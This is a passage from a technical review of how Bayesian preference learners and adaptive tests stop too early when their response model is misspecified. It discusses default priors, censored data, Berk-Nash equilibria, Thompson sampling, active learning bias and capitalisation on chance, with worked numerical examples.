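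Fixing the effect is a fair test because hardly anyone believes the prior. With lengths in metres, the prior gives a chance of more than one in twenty that a fertiliser adds 6 metres to a crop. Another default, the Jeffreys prior for a coin's bias, makes a coin that nearly always lands the same way about ten times as probable as a nearly fair one. De Heide and Grünwald offered several Bayesians who use this prior a bet that is favourable under it, and most refused. They would have won 11 cents if the coin nearly always landed the same way and lost 100 cents if it was nearly fair.

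Some default priors lose even stopping-rule independence, because they depend on the design of the experiment. A popular prior for regression changes with the doses the experimenter has applied so far. If the experimenter planned 40 pots and looks at the results after 23, it is unclear whether to use the prior for 23 pots or for 40, and the two give different posteriors. A preference learner would have this problem if it rescaled its prior on the weights to fit the options it had shown so far.

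| Situation | Posterior independent of the stopping rule | Calibration | Error control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, prior that matches the population | yes | yes | yes for a single null hypothesis, otherwise on average over the prior |
| Default prior, fixed in advance | yes | on average over the prior, but not for particular true values | depends on the test; holds for the t-test |
| Default prior that depends on the design | no | undefined, and fails for particular true values | depends on the test; fails for contingency tables |
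| False response model | yes | no guarantee | no guarantee |

De Heide and Grünwald tested priors, not false response models, so the last row rests on the proofs and the A/B calculation. Their results are still relevant to a preference learner with a sound response model, because its confidence can be right on average over an imaginary population but wrong for the kind of person who actually uses it.

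### When the learner's choices shape its data

Stopping-rule independence applies to the conclusion drawn from a given set of answers, not to which answers the learner collects. Which answers it collects mainly affects the speed of learning when the model is correct and the queries can distinguish the candidate preferences, but can change the conclusion when the model is wrong, because the best-fitting parameter then depends on which queries the learner asks.

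For the passenger who minds only hard braking, the learner inferred a weight of 1.05 on slowness because the slower trajectory braked more gently in 80% of the queries. If that figure were 50%, the passenger would pick the slower trajectory half the time and the inferred weight would be zero. At 20%, the weight would be −1.05, and the learner would become certain that the passenger likes speed. A learner that selects queries by information gain changes this percentage but does not detect the change, because braking is not among its features. Simulation is needed to estimate how strong this active learning bias is in practice.

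*Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) shows how stopping can have the same effect. A manager interviews a candidate and either hires them or rejects them and sees another. The two candidates' qualities are independent, but the manager commits the gambler's fallacy, believing that a good candidate is due after a bad one. If the first candidate is d below average, the manager expects the second to be γ·d better than second candidates usually are. Managers learn the average quality of candidates from their predecessors' records.

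Those records contain a second candidate only where the first was poor. The managers therefore expected nearly all of these second candidates to be unusually good, and on average they were ordinary. Managers attribute the disappointment to the labour market and conclude that second candidates are worse than they really are. When qualities follow a normal distribution and managers hire any first candidate above a cutoff c, the belief they settle on is

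inferred average of second candidates = μ₂ − γ·( μ₁ − E{x₁ | x₁ ≤ c} )

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the true averages, x₁ is the first candidate's quality, and the last term is the average quality of the rejected first candidates.

Pessimism lowers the cutoff because waiting seems less worthwhile. With a lower cutoff, only very poor first candidates lead to a second interview, so managers expect an even larger improvement and are even more disappointed. Suppose both averages are 0, the standard deviation is 1, γ is 0.5, and a rejected candidate cannot be called back. The best cutoff is then 0. If the first managers use it and each later group learns only from the group before, the next group believes that second candidates average −0.40 and lowers its cutoff to −0.27. The belief eventually settles at −0.51 and the cutoff at −0.34. Managers then hire the first candidate 63% of the time, compared with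 50% under the best policy. The average quality of a hire falls only from 0.40 to 0.38, so in this example beliefs suffer much more than decisions.

Neither the fallacy nor the missing data alone makes managers learn the wrong averages. Managers without the fallacy learn the correct averages from the same incomplete records, as we would expect from stopping-rule independence. Managers with the fallacy also learn them if they always find out how good the second candidate would have been. The fallacy can make a manager search too long at first, because a poor candidate raises hopes for the next one. He proves, however, that the cutoff is always too low once beliefs have settled.

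He also shows that a subsidy for longer search makes the settled beliefs more accurate. The subsidy raises the cutoff, so the records include second candidates who followed better first ones. The next managers are less pessimistic and raise the cutoff again. In the numerical example, a bonus of 0.5 for seeing a second candidate moves the settled belief from −0.51 to −0.37. The policymaker does not need to know the true averages. The subsidy would not change the long-run beliefs of managers with a correct model, so a change in long-run beliefs is evidence of misspecification.

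The parallel with preference elicitation is closest when the system fits its response model to past sessions. If it stops whenever early answers agree, it has long sessions only from people who contradicted themselves. Asking some users more questions than the rule requires would broaden the data, much as the subsidy does. He's result doesn't carry over directly to a learner that serves one person once, because no later learner uses its data.

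### Beliefs and actions that support each other

The settled state that He describes is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept Esponda and Pouzo introduced for agents with wrong models. In this equilibrium, the agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best fit, within its model, to the data those actions produce. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such agents converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

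Their instructor, who mistakes regression to the mean for the effect of praise and criticism, shows what the first condition adds. When the instructor follows a fixed policy of praising above-average performances, they come to believe that praise and criticism each shift performance by 0.8 standard deviations. An instructor who acts on that belief will start to criticise good performances as well, limited only by the damage that unfair criticism does to their reputation. If this damage is twice the performance's distance from the average, the instructor eventually criticises 81% of performances. They then believe that criticism raises performance by 0.33 and praise lowers it by 1.43, because they now praise only outstanding performances, which are usually followed by much worse ones.

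An obvious remedy is to keep experimenting. Thompson sampling, a common method in online systems, does this by drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior each time and acting as if it were true. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) show that when both of a learner's two hypotheses are wrong and recommend different actions, the outcome depends on which hypothesis fits better under each action.

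If each hypothesis fits better under the action it recommends, the learner eventually becomes certain of one of them, and chance early results determine which one. Their pricing model, with some numbers filled in, illustrates this. A shop believes that sales at price p are either 12 − 2p or 8 − 2p, so it considers prices of 3 and 2. Real sales are 7.5 − p plus noise.

| Price | Sales if the optimistic hypothesis is true | Sales if the pessimistic hypothesis is true | Real average sales | Real revenue |
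|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the optimist's choice) | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 (the pessimist's choice) | 8 | 4 | 5.5 | 11 |

Sales are closer to the optimistic forecast at a price of 3 and to the pessimistic one at a price of 2. A few days of weak sales early on can push the shop towards the lower price, where further sales strengthen the pessimistic hypothesis. As the probability of that hypothesis approaches 1, the shop almost never draws the other one, so it gradually stops experimenting and loses 2.5 units a period indefinitely. The experiments end without a stopping rule because the posterior becomes too narrow, the same fault that ends a preference interview too soon.

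If each hypothesis fits worse than the other under its own recommended action, the learner never settles, because whenever it leans towards one price, the sales at that price favour the other hypothesis. If one hypothesis fits better under both actions, the learner converges to it, although its recommended action may not be the best. Dai and colleagues derive these outcomes for two hypotheses and two actions, and give only partial conditions for larger sets. They also show that the shop can get stuck in this way only if it overestimates customers' price sensitivity. If it underestimates this, it may switch prices forever.

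### Learners that doubt their own model

A learner that knows its model may be wrong could be more cautious. One formal way to do this is to replace its single prior with a range of priors and judge each plan by the prior under which it does worst. Economists call uncertainty about probabilities "ambiguity". Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, study how long such a learner should keep gathering information.

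Their learner can bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls or on a second urn that favours one colour by a known amount α. It does not know which colour, and it considers every probability from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 that the colour is red, so a larger ε means more ambiguity. Before betting, it can watch a noisy signal about the second urn at a cost of c per unit of time.

More ambiguity makes the learner watch for longer, up to a cutoff. Beyond the cutoff, the learner bets on the known urn at once, without gathering any information. Worst-case reasoning makes each signal seem less informative, so only a long period of watching could change the bet, and beyond the cutoff that period is too long to be worthwhile.

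Epstein and Ji give an example with c = 0.01 and α = 1/8, where the cutoff is at ε = 0.0488. If the second urn is in fact balanced, their formulas give an average watching time of 0.607 with no ambiguity and 0.609 just below the cutoff. Raising ε therefore adds almost no watching time before the cutoff, where learning ends altogether. The effect is larger when c is a tenth as large: the average rises from 40 to 53 before it drops to zero at an ε of about 0.43.

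Epstein and Ji also show that stopping early doesn't depend on the safe urn, using a test in which the learner must accept one of two hypotheses. If the two possible errors are equally bad, the cautious learner may stop even when every Bayesian with a single prior from its range would continue. So a designer who tries several priors and finds that all of them favour another query can't conclude that a worst-case learner would ask it.

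In these results, the learner is unsure of the prior but knows exactly how noisy the signal is. They still suggest that a more cautious preference learner will not always ask more questions. For example, a recommender with a safe default, such as its most popular product, might respond to doubt by asking nothing and showing everyone the default.

A learner could also try to replace a wrong model instead of guarding against it. Eilat and Eliaz (2025) bound what a decision maker with a misspecified model would pay for a better one. The A/B example shows how a learner can underestimate the value of a better model. At 1 unit per query, the learner that wrongly assumes 90% accuracy loses 34.6 units on average, counting both regret and queries, while a learner with the correct model loses 29.9, so the correct model is worth 4.7 units per session. But the misspecified learner expects to lose only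 3.7 units in total, so it would value even perfect knowledge of the person's preferences at 3.7 units at most.

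## Simulations: elicitation with a deliberately wrong model

In a simulation, the experimenter knows what the simulated person really wants, and so can compare a stopping rule's reported confidence with how often the final choice is wrong. Three studies do this with a learner whose model is wrong. One is about preference comparisons, one about tuning expensive systems, and one about selecting a customer-service system, but all three use the same kind of stopping rule. Other studies fix the number of queries in advance and measure only how well the learner predicts or chooses, so they provide less direct evidence about premature stopping.

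### A wrong guess about noise

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested the rule from their drinks example on simulated people with 11 or 15 options. The version of the rule that they recommend accepts a loss of up to 5%, and stops when a bound on the probability of a larger loss falls to 10%. The bound is the earlier one with a small allowance, −log(1 − 0.05) = 0.051, added to the leader's estimated lead over each rival:

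P(loss above 5% | answers) ≤ Σ F( −(x̂ℓ − x̂j + 0.051) / (s·√Rℓj) )

The sum includes each rival's separate chance of beating the leader by more than the tolerance, so it overstates the chance that at least one does when several rivals are close. The system starts with n comparisons, where n is the number of options, and then asks at most 2n more.

Much depends on s, the estimated size of the error in an answer:

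s² = (2·σ₀² + RSS) / (2 + number of spare comparisons)

A comparison is spare if the system could link all the options without it. The answers can contradict one another only if there is at least one spare comparison. RSS is the sum of the squared differences between the answers and the fitted priorities. σ₀ is the designer's guess at the size of an error, and it has the same weight as two spare comparisons. The system starts with one spare comparison, so the guess has two thirds of the weight in the first estimate.

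Suppose the real error is σ = 0.5 on the log scale. Someone who finds one option three times as good as another will then give an answer between 1.8 and 4.9 about two thirds of the time. If the one spare comparison disagrees with the rest by the average amount, a prudent guess of σ₀ = 0.6 gives s = 0.57 and an optimistic guess of 0.3 gives s = 0.38. If the leader looks twice as good as its only serious rival and R = 1, the bound is about 14% with the prudent guess and 7% with the optimistic one, so only the system with the optimistic guess stops. Eight more comparisons would bring the two estimates of s to about 0.52 and 0.47, and the guess would hardly matter, but the system that stopped never collects them.

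The table shows what happened with the prudent guess, in 1,000 simulated sessions per row.

| Options | Real error σ | Average extra comparisons | Sessions that the bound ended | Loss above 5% in those sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 14.0 of 22 | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 16.4 of 22 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.50 | 18.2 of 22 | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 20.2 of 30 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 23.7 of 30 | 49% | 3.5% |
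| 15 | 0.50 | 26.6 of 30 | 28% | 9.5% |

With the optimistic guess, the system stopped earlier. At σ = 0.5, the share of sessions with a loss above 5%, among those that the bound ended, rose to between 17.1% and 17.7%, although the system had calculated the chance of such a loss as no more than 10%.

Even the prudent figures, 7.6% and 9.5%, leave little margin. They come from about 360 and 280 sessions, and their 95% intervals reach 10.8% and 13.5%. The small margin is surprising, because the prudent guess is higher than the real error and the bound overstates the risk when rivals are close. One likely reason is the flat prior on the priorities. The simulated priorities all lie within a ninefold range, so with 15 options the best one is typically only about 15% better than the runner-up. Under a flat prior, a huge lead is no less plausible than a small one, so the prior does not correct for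 errors that happen to make the leader look far ahead. Chance agreement adds to the problem. With the optimistic guess, half of all sessions at σ = 0.5 begin with s below about 0.31 because the one spare comparison happens to fit well, and these sessions are the most likely to end early.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek reach a similar conclusion from their supplementary calibration tests. The bound was conservative when the model matched the simulated people and the system had the correct noise level, but a mismatched model or an optimistic σ₀ could raise the error rate.

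They also compared the rule with a fixed number of comparisons, at least as many as the rule used on average. Three of the twelve contrasts favoured the stopping rule, all at the lowest noise level, and none favoured the fixed number. The earlier A/B comparison with a fixed four queries came out the same way. The rule may therefore pose little risk to a designer who wants good choices for a given number of queries, but it is dangerous for one who relies on the 10% figure.

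The misspecification in these tests is also mild. The simulated errors are independent and equally large in every comparison, as the system assumes. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek found that rounding answers to the nine-point scale real users see made little difference in the two settings they tried, but they did not simulate fatigue, anchoring or the order of the queries.

### Underestimating what the learner has not seen

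Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best setting of a system, such as the training settings of a neural network, when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. The learner tries one setting at a time instead of asking questions, but it also has to decide when another trial is not worthwhile. *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) has the learner stop when its model gives at least a 95% probability that the chosen setting is within a tolerance ε of the best possible one. The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, with parameters for properties such as how smooth the function is and how widely its values range.

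Wilson first gave the learner the true parameters. On random functions with two, four or six inputs, the learner found a good enough setting in 96% to 100% of runs, as promised. He then made it estimate the parameters from its own trials, as happens in practice. The results for four inputs show the effect of this change.

| Noise variance | Parameters | Trials needed for 95% success | Median trials at the stop | Success rate |
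|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | known | 64 | 64 | 99% |
| 0.000001 | estimated | 79 | 61 | 88% |
| 0.01 | known | 94 | 86 | 96% |
| 0.01 | estimated | 157 | 100 | 92% |

The third column gives the smallest fixed number of trials that would have brought 95% of runs within the tolerance. Estimating the parameters makes the search slower, so this number rises, but the stopping rule does not add enough trials to compensate. At the lower noise level, the learner needs 15 more trials than before but stops three trials sooner.

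Wilson observed that the learner sometimes underestimated the range of the function's values and stopped too early. When the estimated range is too narrow, the learner's model implies that no untested setting can be much better than the best one so far, so the calculated chance of a large regret is small. A preference learner that estimates the strength of a person's tastes from a few mild answers could likewise underestimate how much the products it hasn't shown yet could matter to that person.

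A rival rule did worse. It stops when the most optimistic value for any setting is close to the most pessimistic value for the best setting tried. Wilson chose its threshold so that the rule would reach the target when the parameters were known, and it then succeeded in 97% of runs with four inputs and little noise. With the same threshold but estimated parameters, it stopped after a median of 41 trials and succeeded in 66% of runs. Thresholds that designers tune on simulated users, as Bıyık and colleagues did, could fail in the same way.

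In a third of the runs on Hartmann-6, a standard test function with six inputs, the model overestimated the function's smoothness and the search settled in a local minimum of −3.20, outside the 0.1 tolerance around the true minimum of −3.32. Wilson's rule succeeded in 64% of runs. Even a rule based on perfect information about the function would have succeeded in only 67%, because the other runs never tried a good enough setting. The wrong model affected where the search looked as well as when it stopped, and waiting longer would have helped very little.

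The learner did much better on three further test functions and two real tuning tasks, where it estimated its parameters and still succeeded in at least 99% of runs. Wilson is cautious about the real tasks because they were easy, and reports that it was not hard to construct cases in which a poor fit led to a poor stop. He recommends priors that favour rougher functions with a wider range of values, or averaging over the parameters instead of settling on one estimate. He also recommends a large fixed limit on the number of trials, but this only prevents the learner from going on too long.

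### A small error in the wrong place

A much smaller error in the model can do far more damage if it affects the queries the learner relies on. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, consider a firm that must choose one of several automatic ways of handling customer requests. Running an option on a request costs 1 unit. Only a human check, which costs 10 units, shows whether the option handled the request correctly, and one check can cover every option the firm ran on that request. The learner chooses which options to run and when to buy a check.

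Their main example has three options and two equally common types of request, which the learner can tell apart before it obtains a check. The learner considers three hypotheses, each of which gives the success rate of every option on each type of request. It stops when the leading hypothesis fits the data at least 40 times better than every hypothesis that names a different best option. The threshold of 40 corresponds to a 5% limit on the chance of error.

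When the hypothesis "option 2 is best" was exactly right, and the options tended to succeed or fail on the same requests, the learner chose wrongly in 29 of 1,000 runs. Ao and colleagues then shifted the real success rates by 2.5 percentage points without changing any option's average. Option 2 was still best, with an average success rate of 64% against 60% and 54% for the others, but the learner now chose wrongly in 433 of 1,000 runs.

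The probabilities in the paper make it possible to reconstruct why. The table compares the two hypotheses that matter with the shifted rates.

| Request type | Success rates according to | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "option 2 is best" | 60% | 65% | 54% |
| First | "option 1 is best" | 60% | 57% | 54% |
| First | reality after the shift | 62.5% | 62.5% | 56.5% |
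| Second | "option 2 is best" | 60% | 63% | 54% |
| Second | "option 1 is best" | 60% | 57% | 54% |
| Second | reality after the shift | 57.5% | 65.5% | 51.5% |

The two hypotheses differ more on the first type of request, so the learner expects to learn more from checks there. The average numbers of checks and trials in the paper are consistent with a learner that checks nearly every request of the first type and about one in ten of the second. So roughly nine in ten checks are on requests for which options 1 and 2 are now equally good.

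The most informative requests are those on which only one of these two options succeeds. For the first type of request, "option 2 is best" predicts that only option 2 succeeds on 13% of requests and only option 1 on 8%. "Option 1 is best" predicts 9% and 12%. The true figure is 9% for each, and across all three outcomes, including ties, a check on the first type favours the wrong hypothesis very slightly. A check on the second type clearly favours the right one, but the learner makes few of those. The two effects nearly cancel, so the odds move almost like a fair random walk until they happen to reach 40 to 1 on one side or the other. A continuous version of the gambler's-ruin formula gives an error rate of about 41%, close to the 43% that Ao and colleagues found. If the shift went the other way, with option 2 gaining on the first type of request, errors would be rare.

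A designer could easily overlook an error of 2.5 points, and an ordinary test of average accuracy would not reveal it, because the averages are correct. The error causes harm because the learner uses the same model to choose questions, interpret the answers and decide when to stop.

Ao and colleagues also tested a stopping rule that needs no model of the success rates. For each pair of options i and j it computes

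E = average over r = 1, …, 12 of the product of ( 1 + 2⁻ʳ·(Yᵢ − Yⱼ) ) over all requests so far

Here Y is an option's score on a request, between 0 and 1. The formula describes twelve gamblers who start with 1 unit each and repeatedly bet that i will score higher than j. Each bets a fixed share of their money, ranging from 1/2 to 1/4096 across the twelve, and E is their average wealth. If i is no better than j, none of them can expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the chance that E ever reaches W is at most 1/W, however often the analyst looks. With three options, the learner drops option j when E for another option against j reaches 40. Each of the best option's two rivals therefore has at most a 1/40 chance of eliminating it, so the total risk is at most 5%.

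They ran this test 1,000 times on each of 90 versions of reality, including the original ones and others with shifted rates or different correlations. All 90,000 runs ended within 1.5 million rounds, and one chose wrongly. The average cost was 221,201 units, compared with about 2,175 for the model-based learner in the case with 29 errors. These figures are not directly comparable, because many of the 90 versions had closer contests. In the hardest version, only 9 of the 1,000 runs had finished after 20,000 rounds.

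No person will answer that many queries. Even in the easy A/B example, with a 5% limit on error, the test would need 14 answers for A in a row, whereas the model-based learner that assumes 90% accuracy stops after two. The guarantee also requires independent observations, so it fails when a person keeps repeating the same mistake.

### Active learning bias

The learner in that example went wrong partly because of the queries it chose. Active learning bias is the extra error that arises when the queries a learner selects do not represent the choices it must later predict. The studies of this bias described here all fix the number of observations in advance, so they measure how accurate the learner is, not when it would have stopped.

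Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how the bias arises. Suppose a feature x runs from 0 to 1 and a person values it at x², but the learner assumes that value rises in a straight line. If it asks about values of x spread evenly over the range, its best-fitting line is x − 1/6, and the mean squared error over the range is 1/180. But a learner that chooses questions to measure the slope precisely will ask only about the two ends, where a change in slope affects its predictions most. It then fits the line x, with a mean squared error of 1/30, six times as large. This line matches the person's values at both ends, so the learner can't detect the mistake from the answers. If it had assumed a curve of the right shape, either set of questions would have led to the right answer.

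Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) ran a noisy version of this experiment in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. Queries chosen by expected information gain reached the best possible accuracy sooner than random queries when the model had the right form. But when the model was a straight line and the truth was a curve, the chosen queries led to worse predictions than random ones, and the bias was larger the further the truth was from any straight line.

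They then turned to preferences. Each query offers a simulated person a gamble with probability p of gaining G and probability 1 − p of losing L, which the person can accept or refuse. The learner assumes a simple form of expected-utility theory with one unknown, α:

value = p·Gᵅ − (1 − p)·Lᵅ

The simulated people follow cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better:

value = w(p)·Gᵅ − Λ·w(1 − p)·Lᵅ, where w(p) = exp( −(−ln p)^γ )

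The function w distorts probabilities. At γ = 0.5, a 10% chance counts as 22% and a 90% chance as 72%. Λ makes losses weigh more than gains, and Sloman and colleagues drew it at random between 1 and 2. The person turns values into choices by the logistic rule with β = 1. The learner assumes the same rule, so its model misrepresents the person's preferences but not the noise in their choices.

Sloman and colleagues used 200 gambles and ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 queries each. After every query, they scored the learner on how well it predicted responses to all 200 gambles. When the simulated people followed expected-utility theory, adaptive and random queries both ended close to the best possible score, and adaptive queries got there faster. When the people followed prospect theory, adaptive queries led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. A worse fit generally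 meant more bias here too, although the relationship was weaker than with straight lines.

Choosing queries by expected information gain can keep the learner from discovering that its model is wrong. An example is a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing $10. For every α, the learner's formula gives this gamble a value of zero and predicts that the person will accept it half the time. A person with Λ = 1.5 and α = γ = 0.5 would accept it only 33% of the time, so a few such queries would reveal the error. But because all the learner's hypotheses make the same prediction, the expected information gain is zero, and the learner has no reason to ask. Random selection sometimes picks gambles similar to this one.

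The bias was smaller when the learner assumed choices were noisier than they really were, with β = 0.1 instead of 1. The experiments with lines and curves help explain this result. In those experiments, assuming ten times as much noise removed the bias. The assumed noise level affects both which queries the learner chooses and how it interprets the answers, so Sloman and colleagues repeated the test with the queries the learner would have chosen under the lower noise level. The bias fell by nearly the same amount, so almost all the benefit came from how the learner interpreted the answers.

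This remedy may help a recommender less than it improves the scores. In the experiments with lines, the best-fitting line is the same whatever noise the learner assumes. The score improves because the learner spreads its predictions more widely and so is penalized less when they are wrong. A system that has to recommend one option could score better and still recommend the same wrong option. In a further test, with yes-or-no answers, assuming more noise reduced the bias but never removed it.

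Assumed noise affects stopping more directly, although Sloman and colleagues did not measure this. Each answer narrows the posterior less, so the learner needs more queries to reach a fixed threshold. Adaptive selection has the opposite effect. It selects queries to narrow the posterior as fast as possible, so a learner with a wrong model can reach its threshold sooner and with worse predictions.

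### Choosing queries that guard against a wrong model

Random queries avoid this bias but waste many of the person's answers. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, look for a selection rule that keeps most of the efficiency. They start by splitting the learner's mean squared error into three parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best prediction that the model allows and f̂ the prediction that the learner has reached. Then

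error = E{ (f̄ − f*)² } + E{ (f̂ − f̄)² } + 2·E{ (f̄ − f*)·(f̂ − f̄) }

with averages over the cases that the learner will face in use. The first term is the fault of the model, and no choice of queries can change it. The middle term is the distance between what the learner has reached and the best it could have reached. In the straight-line example these two terms are 1/180 and 1/36, and they add up to the 1/30 found above.

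The last term is zero for straight lines but can be nonzero for other models. It is positive if the learner's two errors tend to point the same way, which Tang and colleagues call amplification, and negative if they tend to cancel, which they call de-amplification. They argue that the learner should look for queries where its two errors currently reinforce each other, because reducing the learner's own error helps most there.

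Their selection rule multiplies three scores for each candidate query. The first is expected information gain. The second is higher for queries that make the session as a whole more like the cases in use. The third is meant to favour de-amplifying queries. The learner cannot observe f* or f̄, so it trains a second predictor to fit the answers so far while differing from the current predictor, and it gives a higher third score to queries on which the two predictions are far apart.

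Tang and colleagues tested the rule on fitting a straight line to a curve, locating hidden sound sources, and timing blood samples in a drug study. The learner's model was wrong in each case, and the full rule had the lowest prediction error. In the last two tests it also chose the least representative queries of all the methods, so representativeness cannot explain its success there.

None of the tests involved preferences. Making queries representative might be easier in preference learning than in most settings, since a shop knows its catalogue and can ask about pairs that customers have to choose between. The de-amplifying part is harder to transfer because it depends on a threshold that the designer must set, and Tang and colleagues report that adjusting one of the three properties also changes the others. Their rule determines which query to ask next but not whether to ask one, so a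 learner that combined it with an unchanged stopping rule could still stop too early.

### When the damage is small

Adaptive selection can still work under a wrong model. Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose moral preferences were unstable, noisy or outside the learner's hypothesis space. In some settings, adaptive queries did no better than random ones, or worse. They remained useful when the instability or noise was fairly small and the hypothesis space contained a good approximation to the person's preferences.

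The evidence on a wrong noise level is more mixed. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal et al., 2023) varies the β that a learner assumes when it infers rewards from demonstrations, comparisons and other feedback. Overestimating β could make the inferred reward much less accurate and greatly increase the regret of acting on it. Fitting β to real data for each kind of feedback improved the results, even when people's mistakes were systematic and not just random.

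*Active Preference Elicitation via Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Vayanos et al., 2020) found only mild losses when the learner assumed the wrong noise level. Its method allows for limited inconsistency in the answers and protects against the worst preference that remains possible. It therefore never multiplies up the odds in the way that makes a Bayesian learner overconfident.

Both results can be right, because the harm from a wrong β depends on whether the learner can compensate by rescaling its weights. Compensating is harder when the learner combines several kinds of feedback, because a single rescaling cannot correct a different error in each kind.

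Mild losses after a fixed number of queries are also weak evidence about stopping. If the A/B learner always makes four queries, it recommends the option with more answers whether it assumes 60% or 90% accuracy, so such a test would show no harm from the wrong noise level. The harm appears only when the learner chooses when to stop.

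## Adaptive tests: where premature stopping has been measured

Few studies of preference elicitation let the learner decide when to stop and then check whether it stopped too soon. Educational and medical testing offers more evidence of this kind. A computerised adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far, and many such tests stop once their estimated precision is high enough. Researchers have simulated these tests with the correct statistics for each question, and again with statistics estimated from too few people. Comparing the two shows how much earlier a test stops because its model is wrong.

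### How an adaptive test works

Psychometricians call the questions items and the stock of questions an item bank. Before the test goes into use, a group of people known as the calibration sample answers the items, and the developers use those answers to estimate how each item behaves. In the two-parameter model, which Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, use, the chance that a person with ability θ answers an item correctly is

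P(correct | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises with ability near b. The formula has the same form as the logistic rule for choices between two options.

After each answer, the computer re-estimates θ and picks the unused item with the most Fisher information, which measures how much an answer narrows the estimate:

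information = a²·P·(1 − P)

P·(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so the computer selects items whose difficulty matches the person's estimated ability and, among those, items with high discrimination. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information so far, and the test ends when this error falls below a target. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical overview, describes the aim as reaching a set accuracy with the shortest possible test.

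Paap, Kroeze and colleagues (2017), in *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test*, studied a quality-of-life test for people with chronic lung disease. Its 194 items cover four areas, including fatigue and physical function, and were calibrated on responses from 795 patients. The test ends when the standard error is below 0.316 in every area. In simulations, it used 13 or 14 items for patients near the average and about 20 for those at the extremes. The children's tests in PROMIS, a family of health questionnaires, typically stop at a standard error below 0.40 or after 12 items, according to *Reducing patient burden of PROMs in healthcare*.

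Each part of such a test has a counterpart in preference elicitation.

| Adaptive test | Preference elicitation |
|---|---|
| Item | Query |
| Ability or other trait, θ | Preference weights, ω |
| Two-parameter model | Response model |
| Discrimination, a | β times the size of the difference between the options |
| Target for the standard error | Limit on the width of the posterior |
| Target for the probability of the leading classification | Limit on the chance of error |

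Suppose a learner wants to know how many dollars, ω, an hour of battery life is worth to a buyer, and offers a phone with 4 more hours for $20 more. Under the logistic rule, the log odds that the buyer accepts are β·(4ω − 20) = 4β·(ω − 5). The offer is then a test item with discrimination 4β and difficulty 5. Overestimating β therefore has the same effect as overestimating the discrimination of every item.

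The analogy to preference learning is limited. A test is designed to measure a trait to the same precision whether or not another answer could change anyone's decision. In these studies, "premature" means that the test ended before reaching its intended precision, which is not quite the same as ending while another query was still worth asking. Test developers also estimate separate parameters for each item from many people's answers, whereas a preference learner often uses a single β that its designer chose. In most of these simulations, the model has the right form and only its parameter values are wrong, so a larger calibration sample would solve the problem, but it would not help a learner whose model leaves out a feature.

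### Capitalisation on chance

Calibration overestimates the discrimination of some items and underestimates that of others. These errors may average out over the whole bank, but the computer picks items with high estimated discrimination, and an estimate can be high because the item is good or because its error was large and positive. The chosen items therefore include too many overestimates, a problem psychometricians call capitalisation on chance. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so an estimate that is 20% too high makes an item look 44% more informative than it is. The estimated total grows too fast, and the test reaches its information target too early.

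Suppose a bank has 90 items, all with a true discrimination of 1 and a difficulty that matches the person's ability. Calibration estimates the discrimination as 0.8 for a third of the items, 1.0 for another third and 1.2 for the rest. The test stops once the standard error is no more than 0.40, which requires 1/0.40² = 6.25 units of information.

| How the computer picks items | Calculated information per item | Items before it stops | Standard error it reports | Standard error with the true discriminations |
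|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.257 on average | 25 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Highest estimated discrimination | 0.36 | 18 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

With random items, the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel, and the test has the right length. With selected items, it stops seven items too early, even though the calibration is right on average and every item in the bank is equally good.

Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect in simulations based on an English grammar test that companies use to select staff. With a bank of 788 items calibrated on 500 people, some test takers of middling ability received tests in which more than 90% of the items had overestimated discriminations, compared with about half when items were chosen at random. The adaptive test overstated its information by about 30% over a broad middle range of ability, and by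 close to 40% in places. With a calibration sample of 1,000, the overstatement was between 12% and 24%. A larger bank made the problem worse because it gave the computer more items to choose from whose discriminations were overestimated by chance.

These tests had a fixed length, so they could not stop early. If a test overstated its information by 30% and stopped at a target, it would have only 77% of the information it needed. The ability estimates were about equally accurate in the middle range whichever calibration sample Olea and colleagues used. One likely reason is that an adaptive test settles on the difficulty where the person starts to fail, which is a good guide to ability even if the discriminations are wrong. A developer who checked only the accuracy of a fixed-length test would therefore miss the fault, just as someone who tested the A/B learner with exactly four queries would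 miss its wrong noise level.

Ignoring discrimination and matching items on difficulty alone removed almost all of the capitalisation but made the ability estimates less accurate. A compromise that starts with nearly random items and gradually gives more weight to information reduced the share of overestimated items by 5% to 10% with no loss of accuracy.

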